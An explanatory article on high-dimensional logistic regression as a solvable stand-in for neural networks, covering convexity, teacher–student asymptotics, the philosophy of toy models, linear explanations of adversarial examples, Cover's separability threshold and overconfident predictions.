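# High-dimensional logistic regression as a stand-in for neural networks: what carries over and what does not

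## Logistic regression with as many features as examples

Logistic regression is a statistical model that predicts which of two classes an input belongs to, such as whether an email is spam or whether a patient will develop heart disease. Statisticians were using it for yes-or-no data by the 1960s, especially in medicine, and it remains one of the most common models in the social and medical sciences. More recently, researchers have also used it to study neural networks. Modern networks often have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and older statistical intuition is a poor guide to their behaviour. Logistic regression with a similar surplus of parameters shows some of the same oddities, and its mathematics is simple enough that people can often work out the cause. In *Generalization Error of Generalized Linear Models in High Dimensions*, Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues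 (2020) write that much of the motivation for studying such simple models is to understand deep networks.

### The model and its loss

An input is a list of p numbers, its features, written x = (x₁, …, x_p). The model has one weight for each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and converts the score into a probability with an S-shaped function, the sigmoid:

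P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

The label y is either +1 or −1. A score of zero gives each label probability one half, and large positive or negative scores push the probability of +1 towards 1 or 0. Most software also adds a constant, called the bias, to the score. A feature that always equals 1 has the same effect, so the formulas here leave the bias out.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, score a short film review on six features. The review has 3 positive words, 2 negative words, one "no" (coded as 1), 3 first- or second-person pronouns and no exclamation mark (coded as 0), and the logarithm of its word count is 4.19. The weights, in the same order, are 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7, and the bias is 0.1. The score is 7.5 − 10 − 1.2 + 1.5 + 0 + 2.93 + 0.1 = 0.83, so the model's probability that the review is positive is 1/(1 + exp(−0.83)),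 or about 0.70.

To choose the weights, the usual principle is maximum likelihood: take the weights that make the observed training labels as probable as possible. The probability of n independent labels is a product of n terms. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns the product into a sum to minimize, with one term per example:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−y w·x))

This is the logistic loss, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For the review above, it is 0.36 if the review was positive and 1.2 if it was negative. The loss is large for a confident mistake and small for a correct prediction, though it never reaches zero, however confident the model is.

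With more than two classes, each class k has its own weight vector w_k and score w_k·x. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so P(class k | x) = exp(w_k·x) / Σⱼ exp(w_j·x). In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the six scores are 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, and the class with score 3.2 gets probability 0.74. The loss, called cross-entropy, is still minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, the formula reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. A language model that predicts the next word uses the same formula, with one class for each entry in its vocabulary.

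### Convexity and gradient descent

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. For the logistic loss on a single example, Chan (2020) computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and gets P(1 − P) x xᵀ, where P is the predicted probability. The curvature in any direction v is then P(1 − P)(v·x)², which cannot be negative, so the loss on each example is convex in w. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the loss over the whole training set is also convex in w.

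Because the loss is convex, every local minimum is a global one. Suppose a weight vector w were a local minimum but another vector v had a lower loss. The straight line between their points on the graph slopes downhill from w to v, and the graph lies on or below that line. There would then be points with lower loss arbitrarily close to w, which contradicts w being a local minimum. Shen (2026) gives the practical version in *ML Lab 2*, which is that a point is a global minimizer of a differentiable convex function exactly when the gradient there is zero.

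The logistic loss is convex, but it has no minimum when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly. Doubling w then doubles every score and lowers every term of the loss. Hsu's *Logistic regression* shows that the total tends to zero as the weights grow but is positive at every finite w, so the best weights are "at infinity". When p exceeds n, different weights can also give the same loss, because some direction is perpendicular to all the training inputs. Moving the weights along that direction changes no training score, though it can change predictions on new inputs.

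Ridge regularization fixes both defects. It adds a penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, where |w| is the length of the weight vector and λ > 0 sets the penalty's strength. The penalty curves upwards in every direction, so the sum has exactly one minimum. Practitioners mostly use it against overfitting, because without it a feature that happens to occur in only one class of the training set would get a huge weight. But Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, stress that the penalized estimate exists even when the maximum likelihood estimate does not.

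There is no closed formula for the best weights, so software searches for them step by step. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a little the opposite way. For one example, the move is

step size × (probability given to the wrong label) × y × x

so examples that the model already gets confidently right barely move it. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step for a positive review with three positive and two negative words. All weights start at zero, which makes the probability of the wrong label 0.5. With a step size of 0.1 the two weights become 0.15 and 0.10, and the bias becomes 0.05. The review's score rises from 0 to 0.70 and its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. Note that the weight on *negative* words went up, because this one positive review happened to contain some. Negative reviews have to correct that later.

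Full gradient descent averages this move over all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen example at a time, which takes less computation per step but makes the steps noisier. The usual compromise is to average over a "mini-batch" of perhaps 512 or 1,024 examples. If the step size (or learning rate) is too large, the weights overshoot the minimum, and if it is too small, training is very slow. When a unique minimum exists, full gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to it from any starting point.

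### From one unit to a network

Logistic regression is a generalized linear model, a type of model whose prediction depends on the input only through weighted sums of its features. Other examples are linear regression, which uses the weighted sum itself as the prediction, and Poisson regression, which predicts counts. Emami and colleagues describe these models as single-layer neural networks.

A deeper network stacks such units in layers. Each unit in the first layer passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a nonlinear function, and each later layer uses the previous layer's outputs as its features. In a classification network, the last layer is an ordinary logistic or softmax regression, but training also changes the inner layers and therefore the features that the last layer receives. The loss is convex in the last layer's weights if the inner layers are frozen, but it is generally not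 convex when all the layers are trained.

A small example shows why a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The network has two hidden units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and its score is the sum of the two outputs minus 1. With inner weights 1 and −1, the score is |x| − 1. If the training inputs −3 and 3 have label +1 and the input 0 has label −1, the average logistic loss is 0.19. Swapping the two units changes the inner weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same, so the loss is still 0.19. Halfway between these two points in weight space, both inner weights are zero, the score is −1 for every input, and the loss is 0.98. If the loss were convex, it would be at most 0.19 there.

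Larger networks than these toy examples also have this symmetry. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) treats permutations of hidden neurons as a basic source of structure in network losses, and *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) applies the same swap within every layer of a deep network. A network's loss therefore has many equivalent copies of each solution, and a point with zero gradient is no longer guaranteed to be the best one.

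### Letting n and p grow together

Textbook theory for logistic regression keeps the number of features p fixed and lets the number of examples n go to infinity. In that limit the maximum-likelihood weights are centred on the true weights, and a standard formula gives their spread. Statistical software uses this formula to compute error bars, and students learn that it is reasonably safe to use once n is five or ten times p.

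Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, checked this with n = 4,000 examples and p = 800 features. For estimates of weights whose true value was zero, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of 2.66, but the actual value over 10,000 simulated datasets was about 4.75. This setup has only five examples per weight, and collecting more examples does not help if the number of features grows in proportion.

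The natural limit for such problems is the proportional regime, also called the high-dimensional regime, in which n and p both go to infinity while their ratio κ = p/n stays fixed. Physicists often quote the inverse, n/p. The textbook case corresponds to κ near 0, and Sur and Candès's simulation to κ = 0.2. One has to scale the features so that the scores do not grow with p. Sur and Candès keep the variance of the true score at a constant γ² and call γ the signal strength. In their main example γ² = 5, which puts about 95% of the true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989, so the features only partly determine the labels.

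At κ = 1, with as many features as examples, maximum likelihood fails. The n equations w·x = y, one for each training example, have p = n unknowns, and for randomly drawn inputs they have a solution. That solution reproduces every label, including any wrong ones, so the data are separable and no finite weight vector maximizes the likelihood. (Separability typically begins at a smaller κ.) Studying the model at κ = 1 or beyond requires either adding a penalty or asking where the training algorithm goes when the loss has no minimum.

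### A known rule and a handful of numbers

In the teacher–student set-up, the researcher generates the correct labels and so can measure exactly how well a classifier does. A fixed weight vector w₀, the "teacher", labels randomly drawn inputs. The researcher fits a second weight vector ŵ, the "student", using only the n labelled examples, then compares the two on fresh inputs. Sur and Candès draw each label at random with the logistic probability, so some inputs get the less likely label. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, instead set each label to the sign of w₀·x. Both papers assume Gaussian inputs with independent features.

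The student has p weights, possibly millions, but its prediction on a new input x depends only on the score ŵ·x, and the teacher's label depends only on w₀·x. For Gaussian inputs, these two scores are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their variances and covariance fully determine their joint distribution. Up to scaling, the variances are the squared lengths |ŵ|² and |w₀|² of the student and teacher weight vectors, and the covariance is their overlap ŵ·w₀. Any two students that agree on these three numbers have the same test error and test loss, however much their individual weights differ.

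Aubin and colleagues show that the test error is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the student's weights ŵ and the teacher's weights w₀, so that cos θ = ŵ·w₀ / (|ŵ||w₀|). A new input, projected onto the plane containing both vectors, has a uniformly random direction, and student and teacher label it differently only if it falls into one of two wedges, each of angle θ. If the vectors are perpendicular, the error is 50%, the same as guessing. The length of ŵ doesn't affect the error rate, but it sets how confident the predictions are, and so it affects the loss.

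Sur and Candès show how to do the hard part, which is finding the overlap and the length without running the fit. Where the maximum-likelihood estimate exists, the fitted weights behave on average like α times the true weights plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Three equations determine α, σ and a third auxiliary number from κ and γ alone, so no other detail of the true weights matters. For κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5, the solution is α = 1.1678 and σ = 3.3466. Putting these into the angle formula gives θ of about 22 degrees, so the student disagrees with the teacher's more probable label on about 12% of new inputs. At κ = 0.2, where α = 1.499 and σ = 4.744, the same calculation gives 18%.

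These results describe an infinite limit, but they are also accurate at ordinary sizes. In 68,000 simulated fits with p = 200 and n = 2,000, Sur and Candès measured an average α of 1.1703, against the predicted 1.1678. With p = 800, it was 1.1681. Aubin and colleagues found that simulations with 1,000 features matched their predicted error curves across a wide range of n/p and ridge penalties. They also found that logistic regression with a well-chosen ridge penalty comes extremely close to the lowest error any method could achieve on this task.

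Three tools produce most such equations. Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm whose error at each step follows a simple deterministic recursion, known as state evolution. Emami and colleagues use a version of it only as a proof device. Convexity permits this because, if the loss has a single minimum, the test error there is the same whichever algorithm finds it, so they can analyze the one that is easiest to track. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem replaces an optimization problem containing a large random matrix with a simpler one containing only random vectors, which then reduces to a few scalar unknowns. Salehi and colleagues use it to derive six equations for a general penalty and three for ridge. The replica method, from the statistical physics of disordered materials, is the oldest and most flexible of the three, but it is not rigorous. For ridge-penalized classification,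 Aubin and colleagues proved that it gives the same answer as the min-max theorem.

The replica method can also handle non-convex problems. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) applies it to networks with K hidden units, where the single overlap with the teacher becomes a K × K table of overlaps between student units and teacher units. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) lets the number of hidden units grow without limit, and the errors are again explicit functions of only two numbers, the student's squared length and its alignment with the teacher.

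## What it takes for a convex model to stand in for a neural network

The formulas in the last section describe logistic regression, and they don't guarantee that a fifty-layer network behaves the same way. Biologists have a similar problem when they breed fruit flies to learn about human heredity, and philosophers of science disagree about what justifies applying findings from one species to another.

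### Model organism or toy model?

*What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) describes model organisms as non-human species that biologists study extensively in the hope that the findings will apply to other organisms, especially more complex ones. Such research has a representational target, the phenomenon under study, and a representational scope, the range of organisms the results should cover. When physiologists study frogs to learn how mammals breathe, the target is respiration and the scope is mammals. Claims about logistic regression also need to specify both. "Logistic regression explains why large networks generalize" could be about every network, or only about very wide ones whose features hardly change during training, and the second claim is much easier to support.

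Ankeny and Leonelli use the term "model organism" more strictly than many biologists do. They reserve it for an organism that a research community has standardized and studies as a whole, combining several disciplines, to compare species. They call an animal used for a single line of experiments an "experimental organism".

Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, ask what justifies drawing conclusions about one system from studying another. Their example of a theoretical model is Vito Volterra's pair of equations for predators and prey. Fishing in the Adriatic nearly stopped during the First World War, and afterwards predators made up a larger share of the fish. In Volterra's equations, predators multiply by eating prey, and steady fishing of both species lowers the number of predators and raises the number of prey, so a pause in fishing has the opposite effect.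 The inference from the equations to real fish relies on features that Volterra deliberately put into the model and that real fisheries share.

The squid in which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the nerve impulse was a specimen of a larger class, not a model designed to resemble other animals. They expected their result to apply widely because changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects on nerves and muscles from many species. Biologists also rely on common descent, since related species tend to keep the basic mechanisms they inherited. Both kinds of indirect evidence suggest that the class is fairly uniform.

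Logistic regression is more like Volterra's equations than a model organism. It is a network with a single layer, but that doesn't make it typical of networks, and the two have no common ancestry that would justify generalizing from one to the other. It shares with a deep network only the loss, gradient descent and the form of the final layer, so "solvable toy model" is the better name. *Are Model Organisms Theoretical Models?* adds that a theoretical model only draws out the consequences of what researchers already know or assume about the target. If a proof relies on an assumption that is false of networks, such as that the features never change, it gives no reason to expect the same result in them.

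The distinction depends on how people use a model, not on what it consists of. Levy and Currie point out that the flour beetles in Michael Wade's 1977 experiment on group selection served as a theoretical model, because Wade wasn't trying to learn about beetles in particular. Conversely, researchers sometimes treat logistic regression like a laboratory animal, running a new training method on it to see what happens.

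### Three grades of correspondence

A network and a convex model can correspond in three ways. In an *exact case*, the network computes the convex model. For example, if an engineer freezes a network's inner layers, retraining only the last layer is logistic or softmax regression on the frozen layers' outputs. Any theorem about logistic regression then applies if those outputs satisfy its assumptions. Some very wide networks come close to this without freezing, because training hardly changes their features.

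The network and the convex model have a *shared mechanism* when the same cause produces the phenomenon in both, even though they compute different functions. If only their curves look alike, the relationship is a *resemblance*.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) illustrate in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that a curve can match a network's test performance without explaining it. They took published examples of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, and of grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. They rounded the networks' weights to whole numbers and counted the primes. In both examples the count closely tracked test performance, although it was computed without the test labels.

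The grade applies to a single phenomenon, and the same two models can share a mechanism for one phenomenon but only resemble each other on another.

### From the convex model to the network

An argument that logistic regression explains something about networks has four premises:

1. The phenomenon occurs in the convex model.
2. Researchers know what causes it there.
3. That cause needs only ingredients that networks also have.
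4. Changing that cause in a network changes the network's behaviour as predicted.

Finding a phenomenon in a convex model is enough to refute the claim that it requires depth or a non-convex loss. But it doesn't explain why neural networks show the same phenomenon, because the cause may be different in networks.

The convex model is most useful for identifying what causes an effect. Researchers can change one thing, such as the ratio κ of features to examples, and calculate how everything else responds. In a network, changing the width may also alter how fast the features change and which step sizes work, so it is harder to tell which change caused the result.

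An explanation that relies on the loss having a single minimum, as Emami and colleagues' proof does, doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose loss lacks this property. An explanation that needs only a large number of inputs and a weighted sum is more likely to carry over.

Even when a network has all the ingredients, the cause may be too weak there to matter, or something else may outweigh it, so the argument needs an experiment on networks. Biologists face a similar requirement when they substitute one animal for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the substitute has to respond to manipulation in the same way as its target.

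The phenomenon has a shared mechanism if all four premises hold, but counts as a resemblance if researchers have established only that it occurs in both models. An exact case needs no separate experiment on the cause, but researchers do have to check that the network computes the convex model.

### Adversarial examples

An early explanation of this kind dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to them because the networks are too linear. Before that, a common guess was that the networks are too nonlinear.

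Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most ε. In logistic regression, the way to lower the score as much as possible is to lower every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raise every feature that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_p|) = ε × m × p

where m is the average absolute weight. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has p = 784 features. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the score falls by 3.92, although the average pixel contributes only 0.005 of that. If the correct label had a probability of 0.90 before the attack, its score was ln 9, or 2.20. It is now −1.72, and the probability is 0.15.

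Random changes of the same size barely change the score because they mostly cancel. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the score typically changes by 0.05 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.14, which leaves the probability between about 0.89 and 0.91. The attack changes the score √784 = 28 times as much, and this factor grows with the number of features, p. Goodfellow and colleagues keep the average weight m fixed, so the attack's effect on the score grows in proportion to p. In the high-dimensional regime of the last section, typical weights on independent features shrink like 1/√p to keep the scores from growing, but the attack's effect still grows like √p.

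The effect is just as large on real images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the digits. So the effect occurs in the convex model, and its cause there is simple arithmetic.

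Networks have enough inputs, and they are also linear in a limited sense, because any smooth function is nearly linear for a small enough change, with its slopes in place of the weights. An attacker can therefore compute the slope of the network's loss with respect to each input and move each input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is called the fast gradient sign method. The comparison with a linear model holds only if the network stays nearly linear over changes large enough to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues, who named the method, expected that it would, because engineers design networks to be nearly linear so that they are easy to train.

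A single step of this kind, with ε = 0.25, made a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A radial basis function network, which is far from linear because its units respond only to inputs near a particular point, misclassified 55.4% of its adversarial images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

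The same adversarial images often fool different models, which is hard to explain if each network's errors come from its own peculiar nonlinearities. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a softmax regression and a radial basis function network on the maxout network's adversarial images. When the softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same digit 84.6% of the time. When the radial basis function network and the maxout network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

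Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a maxout network on both clean and adversarial images, and its error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. That fits the calculation above, in which random changes cancel. However, this experiment didn't vary how linear the network was. When they tried to train less linear networks, every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

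Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that a network is linear between an image and its adversarial version. Many common networks are piecewise linear, which means that their input space divides into regions and the output is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every boundary between regions on the straight line from the image to its adversarial version. A network that was linear over that distance would have none. They found many, and usually more than in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of normally trained networks. On average, the slopes along the line differed from those at the original image by more than 250%, so the departure from linearity was large. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones, so they were more linear.

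This last finding is awkward for the slogan that networks are too linear, but it doesn't contradict the arithmetic. All logistic regressions are equally linear, and some are still more robust than others. The attack flips a correct prediction when y w·x, the score in favour of the correct label, is smaller than ε(|w₁| + … + |w_p|). Shrinking all the weights together doesn't help, since both sides shrink equally. Training on worst-case inputs changes the loss for each example to

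ln(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |w_p|) − y w·x))

which is still convex in w, and which rewards weights that produce a large score from a small total. A network can likewise become more linear and more robust at the same time, if its slopes become small compared with its scores.

The change in the slopes is harder to reconcile with a linear model. The attack uses only the slopes' signs, and an average discrepancy of 250% doesn't show how many signs changed, but the tangent plane at the original image is clearly a poor description of the network. Small changes probably add up over many inputs in both models, but the network isn't linear all the way to the adversarial image. Networks also have a possible defense that logistic regression lacks. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a hidden layer can be constant around each training example and still differ between examples, which a linear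 score can't do.

### How much simple models can explain

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that several puzzling behaviours of deep learning can be explained and are not unique to it. One example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. It fits a simple curve to simple data but can also fit pure noise perfectly. Large networks similarly generalize well from correctly labelled images but can also memorize random labels. The polynomial behaves this way without depth, which suggests that depth is not the reason. Wilson attributes the behaviour of both models to a "soft inductive bias", meaning that they can represent almost anything but are biased towards simple solutions among those that fit the data.

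Wilson supports this with a type of bound that is decades old. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained model, in a code that doesn't depend on the data. The number of weights doesn't appear. For n = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

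But the bound doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, raise this problem for statistical theories in general. They credit Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) with clearly stating the statistical view that any prediction method must be expressive enough for real data, control its complexity and be computationally efficient. Networks are obviously expressive. The usual statistical explanation for the other two properties is that training has an implicit bias towards simple functions and that surplus parameters make optimization easy. Simon and colleagues think these answers are important and want to know how training produces both effects.

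Logistic regression is attractive because researchers can prove which solution gradient descent is biased toward. They dispute whether that bias matters in networks. Wilson thinks it is not necessary for good generalization, and cites an experiment in which researchers guessed random weights until the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Guessing is only feasible for small problems, but if the result holds more widely, an explanation based on gradient descent's bias could be correct for logistic regression and mostly irrelevant to networks. Wilson also lists properties that do distinguish networks, above all that they learn their own features.

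Simon and colleagues compare solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. Hydrogen has one electron and an exact solution. Iron has 26 electrons and no exact solution, but physicists still describe its electrons with orbitals known from hydrogen. Hydrogen is a useful guide to iron because the same equation governs both atoms and physicists know what hydrogen leaves out. Logistic regression partly meets these conditions, since it has the same loss and update rule as a network classifier, and the main thing it leaves out is feature learning. That omission is substantial. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that models without feature learning often predict that networks need far more data than they do, and that no unified theory exists for models that have it.

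Jeffares and van der Schaar question whether the phenomena deserve so much attention. Double descent generally doesn't show up when companies scale up language models, and grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets. Accuracy alone also doesn't make an explanation useful. A list of every multiplication and weight update would explain any network's behaviour perfectly without helping anyone understand it. They think these edge cases are worth studying when they force people to revise a broader theory. Double descent, for example, undermined the rule that once test error starts to rise with model size, there is no point in trying a larger model. They argue that even a noisy estimate of which explanations will be useful is better than a random one, in response to the objection that nobody knows this in advance.

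Sceptics doubt that deep learning theory often passes this test. They think it mostly explains what experimenters had already found and has been of little use to the engineers who train large language models. The main exception is a set of rules for adjusting settings such as the step size as a network gets wider, which let engineers tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one. But the sceptics say trial and error or a rough calculation could have produced the same rules.

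The linear account of adversarial examples is a better counterexample. Before 2014, finding each adversarial example took a slow search, so training on them was impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned from linear models that a single quick step should be enough. That step worked and made adversarial training practical, even though later measurements contradicted the linearity they had assumed.

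## The separation threshold and overconfident predictions

Logistic regression can fit any labels when it has as many features as training examples (κ = 1), but the training data often become separable with far fewer features. Just below this separation threshold, a best fit still exists, but its weights are too large and its predictions too confident. Neural networks are often overconfident too, but logistic regression explains only some of the reasons.

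### Cover's count

Suppose the labels are coin flips, unrelated to the inputs. All 2ⁿ labelings of the n inputs are then equally likely, so the probability that the data are separable is the number of labelings that some weight vector reproduces, divided by 2ⁿ. Thomas Cover's 1965 paper on linear classifiers made this count famous, but he had already given it in a 1964 report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, where he credited several earlier authors.

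Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one input at a time. Let S(n, p) be the number of separable labelings of n inputs with p features, and take any one of them. If a boundary that produces this labeling can pass exactly through the new input, then tilting it slightly puts the new input on either side, and the old labeling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labelings that count twice is S(n, p−1). Therefore

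S(n+1, p) = S(n, p) + S(n, p−1)

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle. A single input has two labelings, both separable, and working up from there gives

P(separable) = 2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p−1)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1.

For n = 4 and p = 2, the probability is (1 + 3)/8, or one half. Rotating a line about the origin of the plane confirms this. In a full turn, the line passes over each of the four points twice, flipping its label each time, so it produces 8 of the 16 possible labelings.

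The formula also gives the probability of getting at most p−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. The number of heads is usually within a few standard deviations of n/2, and the standard deviation, about √n/2, is tiny compared with n when n is large. Random labels are therefore separable 32% of the time when n = 20 and p = 9, but with probability below one in a billion when n = 4,000 and the ratio κ = p/n is still 0.45. In the high-dimensional limit, the probability of separability jumps from 0 to 1 at κ = 1/2, which Cover described as a capacity of two patterns per weight.

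Cover's count holds whenever every set of p inputs is linearly independent, which is true with probability one for inputs drawn from any continuous distribution, Gaussian or not. Cover also pointed out that the features can be arbitrary fixed functions of the raw input, so the count applies exactly to the last layer of a network whose inner layers are frozen. If that layer receives 1,000 such features, it can memorize nearly all two-class labelings of somewhat fewer than 2,000 examples, but almost none once there are somewhat more than 2,000.

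### When the features carry signal

Informative features make the classes easier to separate, which lowers the threshold. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out by how much for Gaussian inputs and labels drawn from a logistic model. Rotating the coordinates puts all the signal into the first feature, so that the other p−1 are pure noise. Let V be the first feature, scaled to variance 1, times the label. V is positive more often than not, because the feature tends to agree with the label. The data are separable if some multiple of V plus some combination of the noise features is positive for every training example. This becomes possible at

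κ = min over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²]

where Z is an independent standard Gaussian variable and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero.

Without signal, V is symmetric around zero and the expectation is (1 + t²)/2. Its minimum is 1/2, which is Cover's threshold. With an infinitely strong signal, V is never negative, so the expectation approaches zero as t goes to −∞, and the threshold is zero. At γ² = 5, the signal strength in Sur and Candès's main example, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.33, or three examples per feature.

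Unequal classes also lower the threshold. If 90% of the labels are positive and the features don't predict them, the formula for a model with a bias term gives a threshold of 0.255. In Candès and Sur's simulations with n = 4,000, a finite estimate existed for every such dataset with κ below 0.24 and for none with κ above 0.28.

Beyond the threshold, some weight vector separates the data. Scaling it up always lowers the loss, so no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without bound while their direction converges. Below the threshold, every weight vector misclassifies at least one example. Scaling the vector up makes that wrong prediction more confident, so the loss eventually rises in every direction and has a minimum at finite weights.

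### Inflated weights

The simulation by Sur and Candès with 4,000 examples and 800 features has κ = 0.2, well below the separation threshold of 0.33, so the estimate exists, but it is badly biased. The inflation factor α is 1.499, which means a typical effect is overestimated by about 50%. The estimated weights of features with no effect also vary far more than the textbook formula predicts.

The standard test for whether a feature has an effect in logistic regression compares the best likelihood with and without the feature and converts the difference into a p-value, using a chi-squared distribution. A test at the 5% level should wrongly flag 5% of useless features, but in this setting it flagged 10.77%. At the 0.1% level it flagged 0.627%, more than six times the intended rate. A geneticist who screens thousands of variants at a strict level would report a lot of false discoveries.

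Sur and Candès's theory corrects the test by stretching the chi-squared distribution by a factor that depends on κ and γ. In simulations with κ = 0.1 and 800 features, the corrected 5% test flagged 5.01%. When Sur and Candès replaced the Gaussian features with simulated genetic variants, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2, the predicted factor of 1.499 still fit.

*Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) shows how much data the uncorrected method needs to test all the weights at once. For Gaussian inputs and labels without signal, the chi-squared approximation is accurate only if p^(3/2)/n is close to zero. With 800 features, even 22,600 examples would be too few, because the ratio would still be about 1. At a fixed κ, the ratio equals κ√p, so the approximation gets worse as p grows.

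The weights are too large because the labels are partly random, and with 800 features, some combination of them will correlate with that randomness by chance. Fitting this combination makes the training labels look more predictable than they are, so larger scores reduce the training loss. The inflation factor goes to infinity as κ approaches the threshold.

Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, separate the error in the weights' length from the error in their direction. For small κ, they calculate that the excess length is of order γ²κ, so it grows with the signal strength. They construct another estimator that removes this excess. The direction of the maximum-likelihood weights is already as accurate as any method can make it, up to a constant factor, so much of the problem can be fixed without finding a better classifier.

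### From inflated weights to overconfidence

An input whose true probability of label +1 is 80% has a true score of 1.39. Multiplying by 1.499 gives 2.08, which the sigmoid converts to 89%. Likewise, a true probability of 20% becomes 11%. Errors in the individual weights also add noise to each score, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 at κ = 0.2, so many predictions are much closer to 0 or 1 than they should be.

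A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. It is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are. Unlike accuracy, calibration depends on the length of the weight vector.

For Gaussian inputs, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, give the calibration error in closed form. Take all inputs to which the fitted model gives the score s. Their true scores have a Gaussian distribution with

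mean = (|w₀| / |ŵ|) cos θ × s  and  standard deviation = |w₀| sin θ

where θ is again the angle between ŵ and w₀. Averaging the sigmoid over this distribution gives the fraction of these inputs that really have label +1. With Sur and Candès's values for κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, the mean is 0.48 s and the standard deviation is 1.20. When the fitted model states 90%, the right figure is about 69%, and when it states 99%, the right figure is about 85%. At κ = 0.1, a stated 90% is worth about 81%.

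Bai and colleagues show that a model can be overconfident even when it has too few parameters to memorize its training data. Overconfidence in neural networks is usually attributed to their having enough parameters to do so. The analysis assumes the best case, in which the labels come from a logistic model and there are many more examples than features. In the high-dimensional limit, for small κ, the fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to κ. Textbook theory, which keeps p fixed as n grows, misses this bias and predicts a calibration error that is about as likely to be positive as negative.

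The shape of the sigmoid is partly responsible for the overconfidence. The curve flattens as the score moves away from zero, so if the true score is uncertain, a shift towards zero changes the probability more than an equal shift away from zero. Bai and colleagues prove that any S-shaped function that is concave for positive scores leads to overconfidence at every confidence level. They also constructed a function that curves upwards just above zero, which produced slight underconfidence, but only for predictions between 50% and 51%.

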